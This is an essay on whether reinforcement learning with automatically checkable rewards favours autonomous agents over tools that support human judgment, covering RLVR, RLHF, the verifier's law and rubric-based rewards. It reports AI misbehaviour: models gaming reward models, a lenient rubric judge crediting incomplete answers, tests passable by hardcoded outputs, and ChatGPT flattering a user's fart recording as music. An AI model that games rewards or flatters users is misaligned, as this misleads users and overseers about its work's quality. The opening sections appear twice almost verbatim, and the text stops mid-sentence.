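# Checkable Tasks and Autonomous Agents: Does Reinforcement Learning Favour Agents over Tools for People?

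## The claim that reinforcement learning favours agents over tools for people

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains AI systems by trial and error. A model attempts a task repeatedly, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The technique is decades old. DeepMind used it to build AlphaGo, which beat top human players of the board game Go in 2016. In 2024, developers of large language models (the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors) began to put a growing share of their computing power into RL. The clearest gains came in mathematics and programming, where software can check whether an answer is right.

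People often use those gains to make a prediction about AI in general. They argue that RL works best on checkable tasks, whose results can be judged right or wrong cheaply, quickly and reliably. Such tasks suit AI agents, systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, often with nobody watching. Helping a doctor weigh a diagnosis has no such check. On this argument, agents will improve quickly and AI that supports human judgment will lag. If that is right, the training method itself is an obstacle for anyone who hopes AI will make people better at their work instead of doing it for them.

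### How reinforcement learning works

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the example of adding up all the prime numbers less than 20, which gives 77. Suppose a model makes four attempts. In the first it lists 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 and adds them up to 77. In the second it leaves out 2 and gets 75. In the third it counts 1 as a prime and gets 78. In the fourth it writes 77 with no working. The model puts each final answer in a marked box, so a short program can find it, compare it with 77 and return a score. The four scores are 1, 0, 0 and 1.

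The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In the simplest textbook form, the adjustment is proportional to

$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is an attempt, $r_i$ its score, $\bar{r}$ the average score of the group, and $p_\theta(y_i)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces that attempt. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make the attempt more probable. The average in the example is 0.5, so the two attempts that ended in 77 get a weight of +0.5 and the other two get −0.5. If all four attempts had failed, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing, so RL needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

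An episode is one complete attempt, from the task to the score. Training consists of many episodes, and Lambert notes that it can return to the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times. The improvement also carries over to questions outside the training set and to some other domains.

The fourth attempt, the bare guess, earned the same reward as the first. *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, a report from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, attributes the overconfidence of current models to this all-or-nothing scoring, which rewards a lucky guess as much as careful reasoning and so trains models to answer every question with confidence.

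When a program gives the score, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert was in the group that coined the term while working on an open language model called Tülu 3. The group first planned to call it RL with "ground truth" rewards, but that name suggests a stored answer, which is only one kind of checker. For a programming task, the checker can be a set of tests. If the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, the tests run the function on 0, 1 and 10 and check that it returns 0, 1 and 55. Many different programs would pass, and nobody has to write a correct one in advance. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use this training successfully on a large scale, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

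Most requests to a chatbot have no such test. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. A good response has to be clear, accurate, complete and helpful, and many different responses would do. For requests like this OpenAI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes in three steps. Human raters choose the better of two responses. OpenAI trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model then scores the first model's attempts, and training continues much as it did with the prime numbers. In 2022 OpenAI used human demonstrations, rankings and RL to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and human evaluators preferred it to GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

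The weakness of RLHF is that the reward model scores answers by what raters tend to like. In a 2024 post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" and added that a model trained for long enough finds ways to game it. Developers now use RLHF alongside RLVR. According to Understanding AI, they use it mainly to give models a pleasant tone, keep answers to a sensible length and prevent offensive remarks. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is a mixed form in which one language model judges the output of another against a written list of principles, so the scoring is automatic although no answer key exists.

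Automatic scoring matters because a program can mark millions of attempts, far more than people can. Around 2009 Stephane Ross, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, taught a neural network to drive in a video game called SuperTuxKart. When the network only imitated his driving, small errors took it into situations he had never shown it, where it made larger errors, until the car left the track. Ross fixed this by letting the network drive while he pressed the correct buttons. That was practical because the network could go wrong in only two ways, too far left or too far right. A language model can go wrong in so many ways that no group of people could correct them all.

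### Tools, agents and augmentation

The distinction between tools and agents is older than any of these language models. Karnofsky (2012), then a co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that the staff of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of future AI, had ignored the distinction. His example was Google Maps, which scores many routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, but doesn't drive the car. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another.

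Karnofsky described the difference as two sets of instructions. A tool calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given the data it has, and then shows the user the calculation, the action's likely consequences and the alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation and then executes the action. A programmer who can separate the calculation from the step that follows it can therefore build either version, and Karnofsky thought that this held for nearly all existing software. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show Jeopardy!, acted as an agent on television, but its programmers could instead have had it list its best answers with a score for each.

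Karnofsky cared about this because he thought a very powerful AI in "tool mode" could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than the same AI running as an agent, since it would have no goal of its own and no reason to deceive. He also thought people could extend a tool's autonomy by degrees, letting it collect more of its own data as they found, in one field after another, that they could safely skip a particular human review.

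Language models fit his scheme, though the same model can serve as either a tool or an agent. A chatbot that returns a draft for someone to read and use is a tool. In 2023 two software projects, BabyAGI and AutoGPT, put OpenAI's GPT-4 into a loop. They gave it a goal such as a seven-day meal plan, had it write a to-do list, and prompted it to work through the items one by one. This turned the unchanged model into an agent, but a poor one that tended to lose its place in the list. A person may direct an agent closely or leave it alone, and the agent's autonomy is the share of decisions it makes without a person.

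Augmentation is the use of AI to make people better at their work while they keep directing it. The e-Discovery Team's *The New Stanford–Carnegie Study*, a law blog's account of research on human and AI workers, uses the word for AI that people fit into their existing way of working, and contrasts it with automation. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, says that doctors diagnosing symptoms and judges intervening in court cases increasingly use AI tools in their decisions. It also warns that people who rely too heavily on such tools can make worse choices and lose their expertise. A tool that people like using may therefore fail to augment them.

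### The argument in steps

What follows is a reconstruction. The premises come from different writers, none of whom puts the whole together.

- **(1)** RL improves models fastest on tasks whose results a machine can score.
- **(2a)** Such work is the work of autonomous agents.
- **(2b)** A machine cannot score support for human judgment in the same way.
- **(3)** So RL improves agents faster than it improves tools for people.
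- **(4)** So developers, who follow the returns, build agents.

Premise 1 has the most support, and a generalised form of it is known as the verifier's law. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, reports that the RL which turned GPT-4o into o1 brought its greatest gains in verifiable domains. Will Brown, who leads applied research at the AI company Prime Intellect, describes RLVR as the main way people now think about scaling up RL, though he does so at the start of a talk on how to manage without RLVR. METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, says more cautiously that "we might expect" AI to do better on tasks that an algorithm can score, because RLVR depends on such scores. METR contrasts the tests that accompany a software repair, which run quickly and need no human reviewer, with the quality of the documentation, which is hard to write a test for.

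In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Helen Toner asks in which fields, beyond mathematics and programming, a machine can grade answers to hard problems, and how far improvement in those fields will spill over into others. She leaves both questions open, and both bear on the argument. If spillover is large, RL on mathematics will also make models better at advising doctors, and the premise will support the argument much less, even if it is true of the training tasks.

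Premise 2b also has defenders. Understanding AI observes that it is easy to judge a game of Go by who won, but much harder to judge a poem or a legal brief automatically. Karpathy asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarising an article. These remarks concern writing in general. Forethought, a research organisation, comes closer to the premise because it discusses AI tools that help people reason and sort good information from bad. It points out that in many areas of epistemics, people find it hard to say what counts as good, which makes the tools harder to assess.

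The argument needs premise 2a, so I would expect to find an explicit defence of it, but the writers who hold the other premises do not offer one.

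## The claim that reinforcement learning favours agents over tools for people

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains AI systems by trial and error. A model attempts a task, each attempt gets a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The technique is decades old, and DeepMind used it to build AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players of the board game Go in 2016. RL became more important from 2024, when the developers of large language models (the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors) began to put a growing share of their computing power into it. The clearest gains came in mathematics and programming, where software can check whether an answer is right.

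People often generalise from those gains and predict that AI agents will improve quickly while AI that supports human judgment lags. They argue that RL works best on checkable tasks, whose results can be judged right or wrong easily, quickly and reliably. Such tasks suit agents, which choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, often with nobody watching. Helping a doctor weigh a diagnosis offers no such check. If they are right, the training method itself is an obstacle to AI that makes people better at their work instead of doing it for them.

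### How reinforcement learning works

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. Suppose that a model makes four attempts. In the first, it lists 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 and adds them up to 77. In the second, it leaves out 2 and gets 75. In the third, it counts 1 as a prime and gets 78. In the fourth, it writes 77 with no working. The model puts each final answer in a marked box, so a short program can find it, compare it with 77 and return a score. The four scores are 1, 0, 0 and 1.

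The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In the simplest textbook form, the adjustment is proportional to

$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is an attempt, $r_i$ is its score, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score, and $p_\theta(y_i)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces that attempt. The gradient term is the direction of parameter change that makes the attempt more probable. The average in the example is 0.5, so the two attempts that ended in 77 get a weight of +0.5 and the other two get −0.5. If all four had failed, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing, so RL needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

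An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the task to the score. Training repeats this cycle, and Lambert notes that it can return to the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times. The resulting improvement also carries over to questions outside the training set and to some other domains.

The fourth attempt, the bare guess, earned as much as the first. *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, a report from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, attributes the overconfidence of current models to this all-or-nothing scoring. A lucky guess earns the same reward as careful reasoning, so over time the model learns to answer every question with confidence.

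Reinforcement learning in which a program gives the score is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert was part of the group that coined the term while working on Tülu 3, an open language model. The group first planned to call it RL with "ground truth" rewards, but a stored answer is only one kind of checker. A programming task can be checked with a set of tests. If the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, the tests run the function on 0, 1 and 10 and check that it returns 0, 1 and 55. Many different programs would pass, and nobody has to write down the correct one in advance. The first models to use this training successfully were o1, from OpenAI, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

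Most requests to a chatbot have no such test. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. A good response has to be clear, accurate, complete and helpful, and many different responses would do. For requests like this OpenAI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes in three steps. Human raters choose the better of two responses, many times over. OpenAI trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model then scores the first model's attempts, and the rest of the procedure is much the same as with the prime numbers. AI Engineer's *Diogo Almeida*, a conference profile of one of the researchers, reports that evaluators preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human demonstrations and rankings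 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

RLHF's weakness is that its reward model scores what raters tend to like. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "just a vibe check" in a 2024 post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, and added that a model under long training finds ways to game it. Developers now use RLHF alongside RLVR. According to Understanding AI, RLHF is now mainly used to shape manner, giving models a pleasant personality, keeping answers to a sensible length and preventing offensive remarks. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is one mixed form, in which one language model judges another's output against a written list of principles, so the scoring is automatic although no answer key exists.

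Understanding AI uses a video game to show why the scale of automatic scoring matters. Around 2009 Stephane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, taught a neural network to drive in SuperTuxKart. When the network only imitated his driving, small errors took it into situations he had never shown it, where it made larger errors, until the car left the track. Ross fixed this by letting the network drive while he pressed the correct buttons. This was possible because the network could go wrong in only two ways, too far left or too far right. A language model can go wrong in too many ways for any group of people to correct, but a program can mark millions of attempts.

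### Tools, agents and augmentation

The distinction between tools and agents is older than these language models. Karnofsky (2012), then a co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the staff of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of future AI, for neglecting it. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, but does not drive the car. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another.

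Karnofsky described the difference as two sets of instructions. A tool calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given the data it has, and then presents the calculation to the user, with the likely consequences and the alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation and then executes the action. A programmer who can separate the calculation from what follows can therefore choose either version, and Karnofsky thought this was possible for nearly all modern software. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show Jeopardy!, acted as an agent on television, but it could have listed its best answers with a score beside each.

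Karnofsky cared about this for safety reasons. He thought that a very powerful AI in "tool mode" could be extraordinarily useful and far less dangerous than an agent, since it would have no goal of its own and no reason to deceive. He also thought people could gradually give a tool more freedom to collect data as they learned, field by field, which human reviews they could safely skip.

Language models fit his scheme, but the same model can serve as either a tool or an agent. A chatbot that returns a draft for someone to read and use is a tool. In 2023 two software projects, BabyAGI and AutoGPT, turned OpenAI's GPT-4 into an agent by running it in a loop, without changing the model. According to Understanding AI, they gave it a goal such as a seven-day meal plan, had it write a to-do list, and then prompted it to work through the items one by one. It was a poor agent and tended to lose its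 place in the list. An agent's autonomy is the share of decisions it makes without a person, so it depends on how closely a person directs it.

Augmentation is the use of AI to make people better at their work while they keep directing it. The e-Discovery Team's *The New Stanford–Carnegie Study*, a law blog's account of research on human and AI workers, uses the word for AI that people fit into their existing way of working, and contrasts it with automation. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, says AI tools increasingly play a part in complex decisions, such as how doctors diagnose symptoms and how judges intervene in court cases. It warns that people who rely too heavily on these tools can make worse choices and lose their expertise. A tool that people like using may therefore fail to augment them.

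### The argument in steps

In the form below, the argument is a reconstruction. The premises come from different writers, none of whom puts the whole together.

- (1) RL improves models fastest on tasks whose results a machine can score.
- (2a) Work on such tasks is the work of autonomous agents.
- (2b) A machine cannot score support for human judgment in the same way.
- (3) So RL improves agents faster than it improves tools for people.
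- (4) So developers, who follow the returns, build agents.

Premise 1 has the most support, and a generalised form of it is known as the verifier's law. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, reports that the RL used to turn GPT-4o into o1 helped most in verifiable domains. Will Brown, who leads applied research at the AI company Prime Intellect, describes RLVR as the main way people now think about scaling up RL, though he says this at the start of a talk on RL without verifiable rewards. METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, is more cautious, writing that because RLVR depends on scores an algorithm can compute, "we might expect" AI to do better on tasks that can be scored this way. METR contrasts the tests that accompany a software repair, which run quickly and need no human reviewer, with the quality of the documentation, which is hard to test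 automatically.

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, leaves open where else, beyond mathematics and programming, a machine can grade answers to hard problems, and how far improvement in those areas will spill over into other tasks. The second question is the more difficult one for the argument. If RL on mathematics also makes a model a much better adviser to doctors, premise 1 can be true of the training tasks, but we could infer little from it about which products will lag.

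Premise 2b holds that support for judgment is hard to score. Understanding AI observes that a developer can judge a Go program by whether it wins, but that judging a poem or a legal brief automatically is much harder. Karpathy asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarising an article. Both remarks concern pieces of writing, whoever produces them. Forethought, a research organisation, addresses the premise more directly, because it discusses AI tools that help people process information. It points out that in many areas of epistemics it is hard to say what counts as good, which makes the tools harder to assess.

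People usually arrive at Premise 2a by association. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes the field's recent shift from models that produced single responses, which developers tuned to human preferences or benchmark scores, to "autonomous decision-makers" that plan, use software tools and adapt. It covers what researchers have been building but gives no reason why checkable work should need a system that works alone. Even so, a reader can easily come away associating preferences with chatbots and people, and hard tasks with agents and independence.

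By the end of 2023 most people had given up on the early agents AutoGPT and BabyAGI, but in the second half of 2024 agents appeared that could finish multi-step programming tasks. Understanding AI credits RL for this change, because a model that has practised by trial and error is better at recovering from its own mistakes and so less likely to drift as a task gets longer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* likewise finds dramatic improvement in reasoning and in the agentic pursuit of objectives such as software engineering. Both works are good evidence that RL helps agents, but neither compares the gains of agents with those of tools for people, as premise 3 requires.

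SemiAnalysis reports that specialist firms copy the websites of companies such as DoorDash and sell the copies, often for about $20,000 each, to AI laboratories, which use them to train agents to navigate the real sites. OpenAI has bought hundreds. In *Interaction Models*, Thinking Machines, an AI company that wants models to work with people in real time, says that laboratories often treat autonomous work as the most important capability. It quotes the documentation of a recent leading model, whose developer found the benefits "less clear" when people worked with it hands-on and got more out of it in long autonomous runs. But Thinking Machines blames the interface for this. Current models take in nothing while they are writing and wait idle while the user types, so the person has little chance to contribute. This supports the outcome in premise 4 but gives it a different cause. Gwern, in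 *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, also expects agents to win, but because of economics and what a system gains by acting.

### Almeida on assistance and automation

Almeida's *What's next after RLHF?* (2026), a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, makes the most direct link between training methods and ways of working. Diogo Almeida helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI and now runs the company TypeSafe. He asks why AI can solve open problems in mathematics while customer service still needs people to make the decisions. He answers that assistance aims to please the human in the loop, whereas automation aims to remove the human, so that the work runs on a server nobody looks at. RLHF optimises for human preference, so he concludes that it made today's AI very good at assistance but unfit for automation.

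He classes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as assistance, arguing that its developers still train it with RLHF and that its job includes how it converses with the programmer.

Almeida does not regard RLVR as the training for automation. He says that Claude Code would look "very, very different" if its developers had used RLVR alone, and that models sometimes become good at agentic work while they stop following what the user wants. But he regards this as a trade-off between RLHF and RLVR, and says that both "do not add to the automation component". On his account, RLHF aims at human preference, RLVR aims at pure correctness, and dependable automation needs calibrated decisions. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its record, so that answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. When a listener asked whether TypeSafe's own method was a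 form of RLVR, he replied that it was "definitely not RLVR". According to the notes to Almeida (2026), *Jev CEO*, a recording the conference has since renamed, TypeSafe launched its first model on September 15, using a method it calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions.

So Almeida supports only half of what the argument needs. He ties one kind of training to one way of working, but he denies the link between checkable rewards and autonomy. He also describes a present that is nearly the reverse of the predicted one. He thinks AI does well with a person in the loop, and he calls the amount of work it automates a rounding error. His account calls for some caution, because he was promoting a company whose product depends on this diagnosis and he offered no measurements of reliability. His "assistance" also differs from augmentation. In one of his examples, a user sent ChatGPT a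 recording of fart noises as his own music, and it praised the eerie atmosphere. The reply may have pleased the user, but it did not improve his judgment of music.

The main objection to the argument is that premise 2a confuses whether a task's result can be checked with whether a system works without a person. A person can direct every step of a system's work on a checkable task, and an agent can work alone on a task that no program can check.

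## What makes a task checkable

Whether anyone can judge a result easily, quickly and reliably depends on the checker as well as the task. A checker can fail by accepting a wrong result or by rejecting a right one. The three Fibonacci tests, for example, would pass a program that stored the three expected answers and gave wrong answers for every other number. A sound checker never accepts a wrong result, and no finite set of tests is sound for a function that has to work on any number.

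A checker that accepts wrong answers does the most damage when the model is usually wrong. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. The checker then accepts one right answer and about five wrong ones. It is correct about 95% of the time, but about five-sixths of the reward goes to wrong answers.

### The verifier's law

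The best-known account of why this matters for training is Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). Wei, an AI researcher, observes that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. His law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

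- Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Speed: a checker can judge a solution in a few seconds.
- Scalability: checkers can judge many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: a checker can rank solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

Sudoku has the first four properties. A solver may have to try and abandon many arrangements of digits, but a program can check a finished grid by confirming that each of the 27 groups (nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes) contains every digit once and that the original clues are still there. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a paper on language models as checkers, notes that the computing time needed to solve a puzzle grows exponentially with its size, while the time needed to check it grows only polynomially. Sudoku lacks the fifth property because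 a grid is either right or wrong. Wei thinks this matters little, since averaging the results over many puzzles gives a continuous score.

His second example, the sum of two 900-digit numbers, has no asymmetry because checking it takes about as much work as adding. But a computer can add the numbers in an instant and everyone agrees on the answer, so the sum also has the first four properties and would be easy to use in training. The law therefore depends on how much work a check takes, and the ratio of that work to the work of solving matters much less than Wei's title suggests. The ratio does matter to a person who checks by hand, because they gain little by delegating a task if they must redo it to check it.

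The third example is a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli". Anyone can propose it in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Each new diet would need its own trial, and the results would be noisy because people differ and don't keep to diets. People could also disagree about what counts as a benefit, since a diet could reduce weight without lengthening life.

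As evidence for the law, Wei says that most benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because if hard-to-check tasks seldom become benchmarks, we can't judge from benchmark results how well AI does on them.

In November 2025 Karpathy described much the same idea as the extent to which an AI can "practice" a task. He said the practice environment has to be resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt, efficient, so that it can make many attempts, and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Wei's list has no equivalent of the reset condition. A company knows whether a negotiation ended in a signed contract, but it can't rerun the same negotiation a thousand times with the same counterpart. Karpathy's list,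 however, requires only an automated score, which an RLHF reward model can supply even if people disagree with it. Neither list includes the further condition that the model succeeds at least occasionally. On one research task in *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, the earliest models were so far from correct that a check would have had nothing to grade.

Neither Wei nor Karpathy makes it a condition that the system works without a person.

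### Who holds the check

Competition mathematics problems are easy to check when training a model but hard to check when using it. The developer has the answer key, but a person who later gives the model a new problem does not. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* argues that without the key, verifying a solution is almost as hard as producing one, because a verifier mostly needs the derivation, which a short final answer doesn't contain.

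Some problems can be checked without knowing the best answer in advance. Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons, which Google's AlphaEvolve can work on by guessing and checking. A program can measure any proposed arrangement and compare it with the best one so far, so the system can run the check itself while it works.

A system can also write its own check. Given only a description of a program, a model can write tests from it and then revise the program until it passes. *Rethinking Verifiability* calls such checks weak, meaning that they can differ from the true one. If the model misread the description, its tests will probably contain the same misreading. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) covers the checkers developers have built to help models while they work, and notes that some tasks are easy to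 solve but hard to verify. Models are also limited in how well they can check one another. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found a strong correlation, across a range of tasks, between models' accuracy at solving and at checking, so a model is likely to be a poor checker on tasks that models find hard.

The user is often less able to check a result than either the trainer or the system. Suppose a property manager asks an assistant which of 200 leases contain a break clause. The question has an objective answer, and a trainer with a set of labelled leases could score millions of attempts. The manager can confirm each lease on the list by reading the clause, but has to read all the others to be sure the assistant missed none.

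Web search results are easier for the user to check. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) counts a link among the easy cases because the reader can click on it, though the reader still has to read the page to know whether it supports the claim. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls that models needed to find answers online and to check them. Checking took fewer calls on most of the deep-research tasks, and the difference grew as the tasks got harder.

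Users may also be checking the wrong thing. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave feedback to a coding agent after seeing only its output. None of the tasks fully succeeded, because the bugs were in code they couldn't see. When people could see the code, the agent's work began to converge on a solution.

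*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) sets two conditions for safe automation. The machine must do the task for less than a person's wage, and the human cost of verifying the result must stay below a limit. On this view, people don't need to understand how an agent works if they can verify what it produced. The paper's cautionary example is thalidomide, which chemists could synthesise before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

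Premise 2a, which says that checkable work is the work of autonomous agents, has a gap because it matters who can check the work. RL requires that the trainer can check it, while leaving an agent alone safely requires that the system or the user can. A competition problem with a hidden answer meets the first requirement but not the second, because only the trainer has the answer.

### Why some checks are hard

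A task can be hard to check for several reasons, which have different remedies. One is that checking can take a lot of time. Wei points out that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. A developer with enough money can pay for the fact-checking, or for enough of it to train on.

Other checks are slow. Measuring the effect of a diet over ten years takes ten years, however much money is available. A trainer can use a faster but noisier substitute, such as cholesterol after a month. Past cases with known outcomes also help: a model can practise on forecasting questions from past years, as long as its training data don't contain the answers.

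A third difficulty is that people disagree about the right answer. Suppose that 70% of readers prefer one summary of an article and 30% prefer another. A checker that always gives the same verdict can agree with at most 70% of them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that no deterministic checker can be perfectly accurate on tasks where people's disagreement is irreducible. Adding raters would give a better measure of the disagreement but would not remove it.

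Finally, the goal may be unclear. Someone who asks for help choosing a career may not know what would count as a good choice until they have looked at several. Part of the work is deciding what they want, so a checker has nothing to compare the advice with.

According to Premise 2b, a machine cannot score support for human judgment in the way it scores mathematics, but the premise does not distinguish between these difficulties. Help with a doctor's diagnosis is often only slow or expensive to check, because a biopsy or the later course of the illness may settle the question. Hospital records of past cases could then serve as an answer key. Career advice is a much better example for the premise.

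### The ladder of checks

Ding and colleagues rank the checks available to AI research agents in eight tiers, based on soundness (whether passing the check guarantees that the claim is true) and resistance to gaming (whether the agent can pass without justifying the claim).

| Tier | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Proof assistant | Theorem proving |
| II | Executable tests and rewards for intermediate steps | Coding agents |
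| III | Physical measurement or simulator | Robotic laboratories |
| IV | Citations and sources | Literature reviews |
| V | Proxy rewards, including learned ones | Research loops closed by a mechanical check |
| VI | Judgment of human experts | Human–AI collaboration |
| VII | Weak signals between agents, and logs | Multi-agent frameworks |
| VIII | The model's own judgment | Language models as judges |

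Human experts rank below automatic tests because a system can mislead an expert more easily than it can pass a test it should fail. The ranking leaves out how much each check covers. An expert may notice that an experiment addresses the wrong question, which a passing test would never show.

A proof assistant, software that checks every step of a formal proof, is at the top. It can still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement if the formal version differs from what the mathematician meant, which is known as the faithfulness gap. Ding and colleagues therefore put the proof in Tier I but the translation into formal language in Tier V or VIII. They also separate the tested and untested parts of other systems. An astronomy agent's follow-up observations test its decision about where to point a telescope, but nothing in the loop tests its interpretation of the spectrum. In a chemistry laboratory,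 the instruments confirm that a reaction took place, but nothing tests the language model's explanation of why.

It matters whether a check covers the whole job or one step of it. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely or could handle a million visitors, so the example is convincing only for the part of the job that shows on the screen. Ding and colleagues warn that readers often let the best-checked part of a result lend credibility to the rest.

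They also claim that a field's trustworthiness "under autonomy" rises with the strength of the check it allows. This supports treating checkability and autonomy as separate, although it may sound as though they belong together. The claim is about how far to trust a system that is already autonomous, which makes sense only if autonomous systems can have weak checks, and the survey finds many that do.

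Ding and colleagues' survey coded 24 working research systems for autonomy and, separately, for how anyone could verify their results. Nine reached its closed-loop level of autonomy. Seven of these closed the loop with a mechanical or executable check, one had its authors' claim of closure without outside confirmation, and one, CAMEO, had external validation by physical experiment. CAMEO is a materials-research system from 2020 that predates agents built on language models. The survey also finds that agentic research is scarcest in the fields with the soundest checks. The sample is small, the coders agreed less about autonomy than about which files a system's developers had released, and the ladder rests on argument rather than on measured error rates for each tier.

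Seven of the nine loops ran on an automatic signal, which gives the original argument some support. An unattended system needs a signal to determine whether it continues or stops, but that signal can be a poor guide to the truth, so the requirement is much weaker than checkability as defined above. The survey also gives people a prudential reason to allow agents more freedom where checks are strong, but this doesn't oblige anyone to leave the work to the agent.

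### Making a task checkable

People can make a task more checkable by doing some of the work in advance. Wei gives the examples of answer keys for competition problems and test cases for programming exercises. Preparation may cover only some answers. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a checker can confirm many answers from a list of famous players but will still need to research an obscure name.

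For open-ended answers the usual preparation is a rubric, a checklist of what a good response should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a small language model on medicine and science. Another language model wrote a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question, working from a reference answer, and a third model acted as judge. In the more transparent of their two scoring methods, the reward is the weighted share of the items that the response satisfies:

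$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response satisfies item $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the item's weight. RLVR is the special case where the only item is whether the answer is correct.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric has seven items, whose weights in training (1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall) add up to 5.3. A response that applies the formula and uses the patient's readings correctly, but recommends the whole 780 at once and satisfies no other item, earns 1.7 out of 5.3, or 0.32, even though its advice is dangerous. A safe answer earns far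 more.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. This improved results over a judge without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with checklists written by doctors, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In another experiment, on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the model scored 23.9% after training with a plain judge, 31.7% when the judge could compare each response with a reference answer, 32.0% with rubrics written without reference answers, and 35.9% with rubrics written from them. Much of the improvement came from having a good answer to compare with, which someone has to supply first.

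The 31% should also be discounted because the same model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers both in training and in the HealthBench evaluation. The gain on the multiple-choice questions is smaller but more reliable. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) later tested GPT-4o-mini as a training judge against a panel of three stronger models. Among the rubric items for which the judge had newly begun to give credit, the share that the whole panel rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Often an item asked for two things and the judge gave credit for an answer that included only one.

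With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, and did not rise. But better judging did not fix the rubrics. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate and less concise. The panel is made up of language models too, though Mahmoud and colleagues found that its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

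A simple equation in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the pattern:

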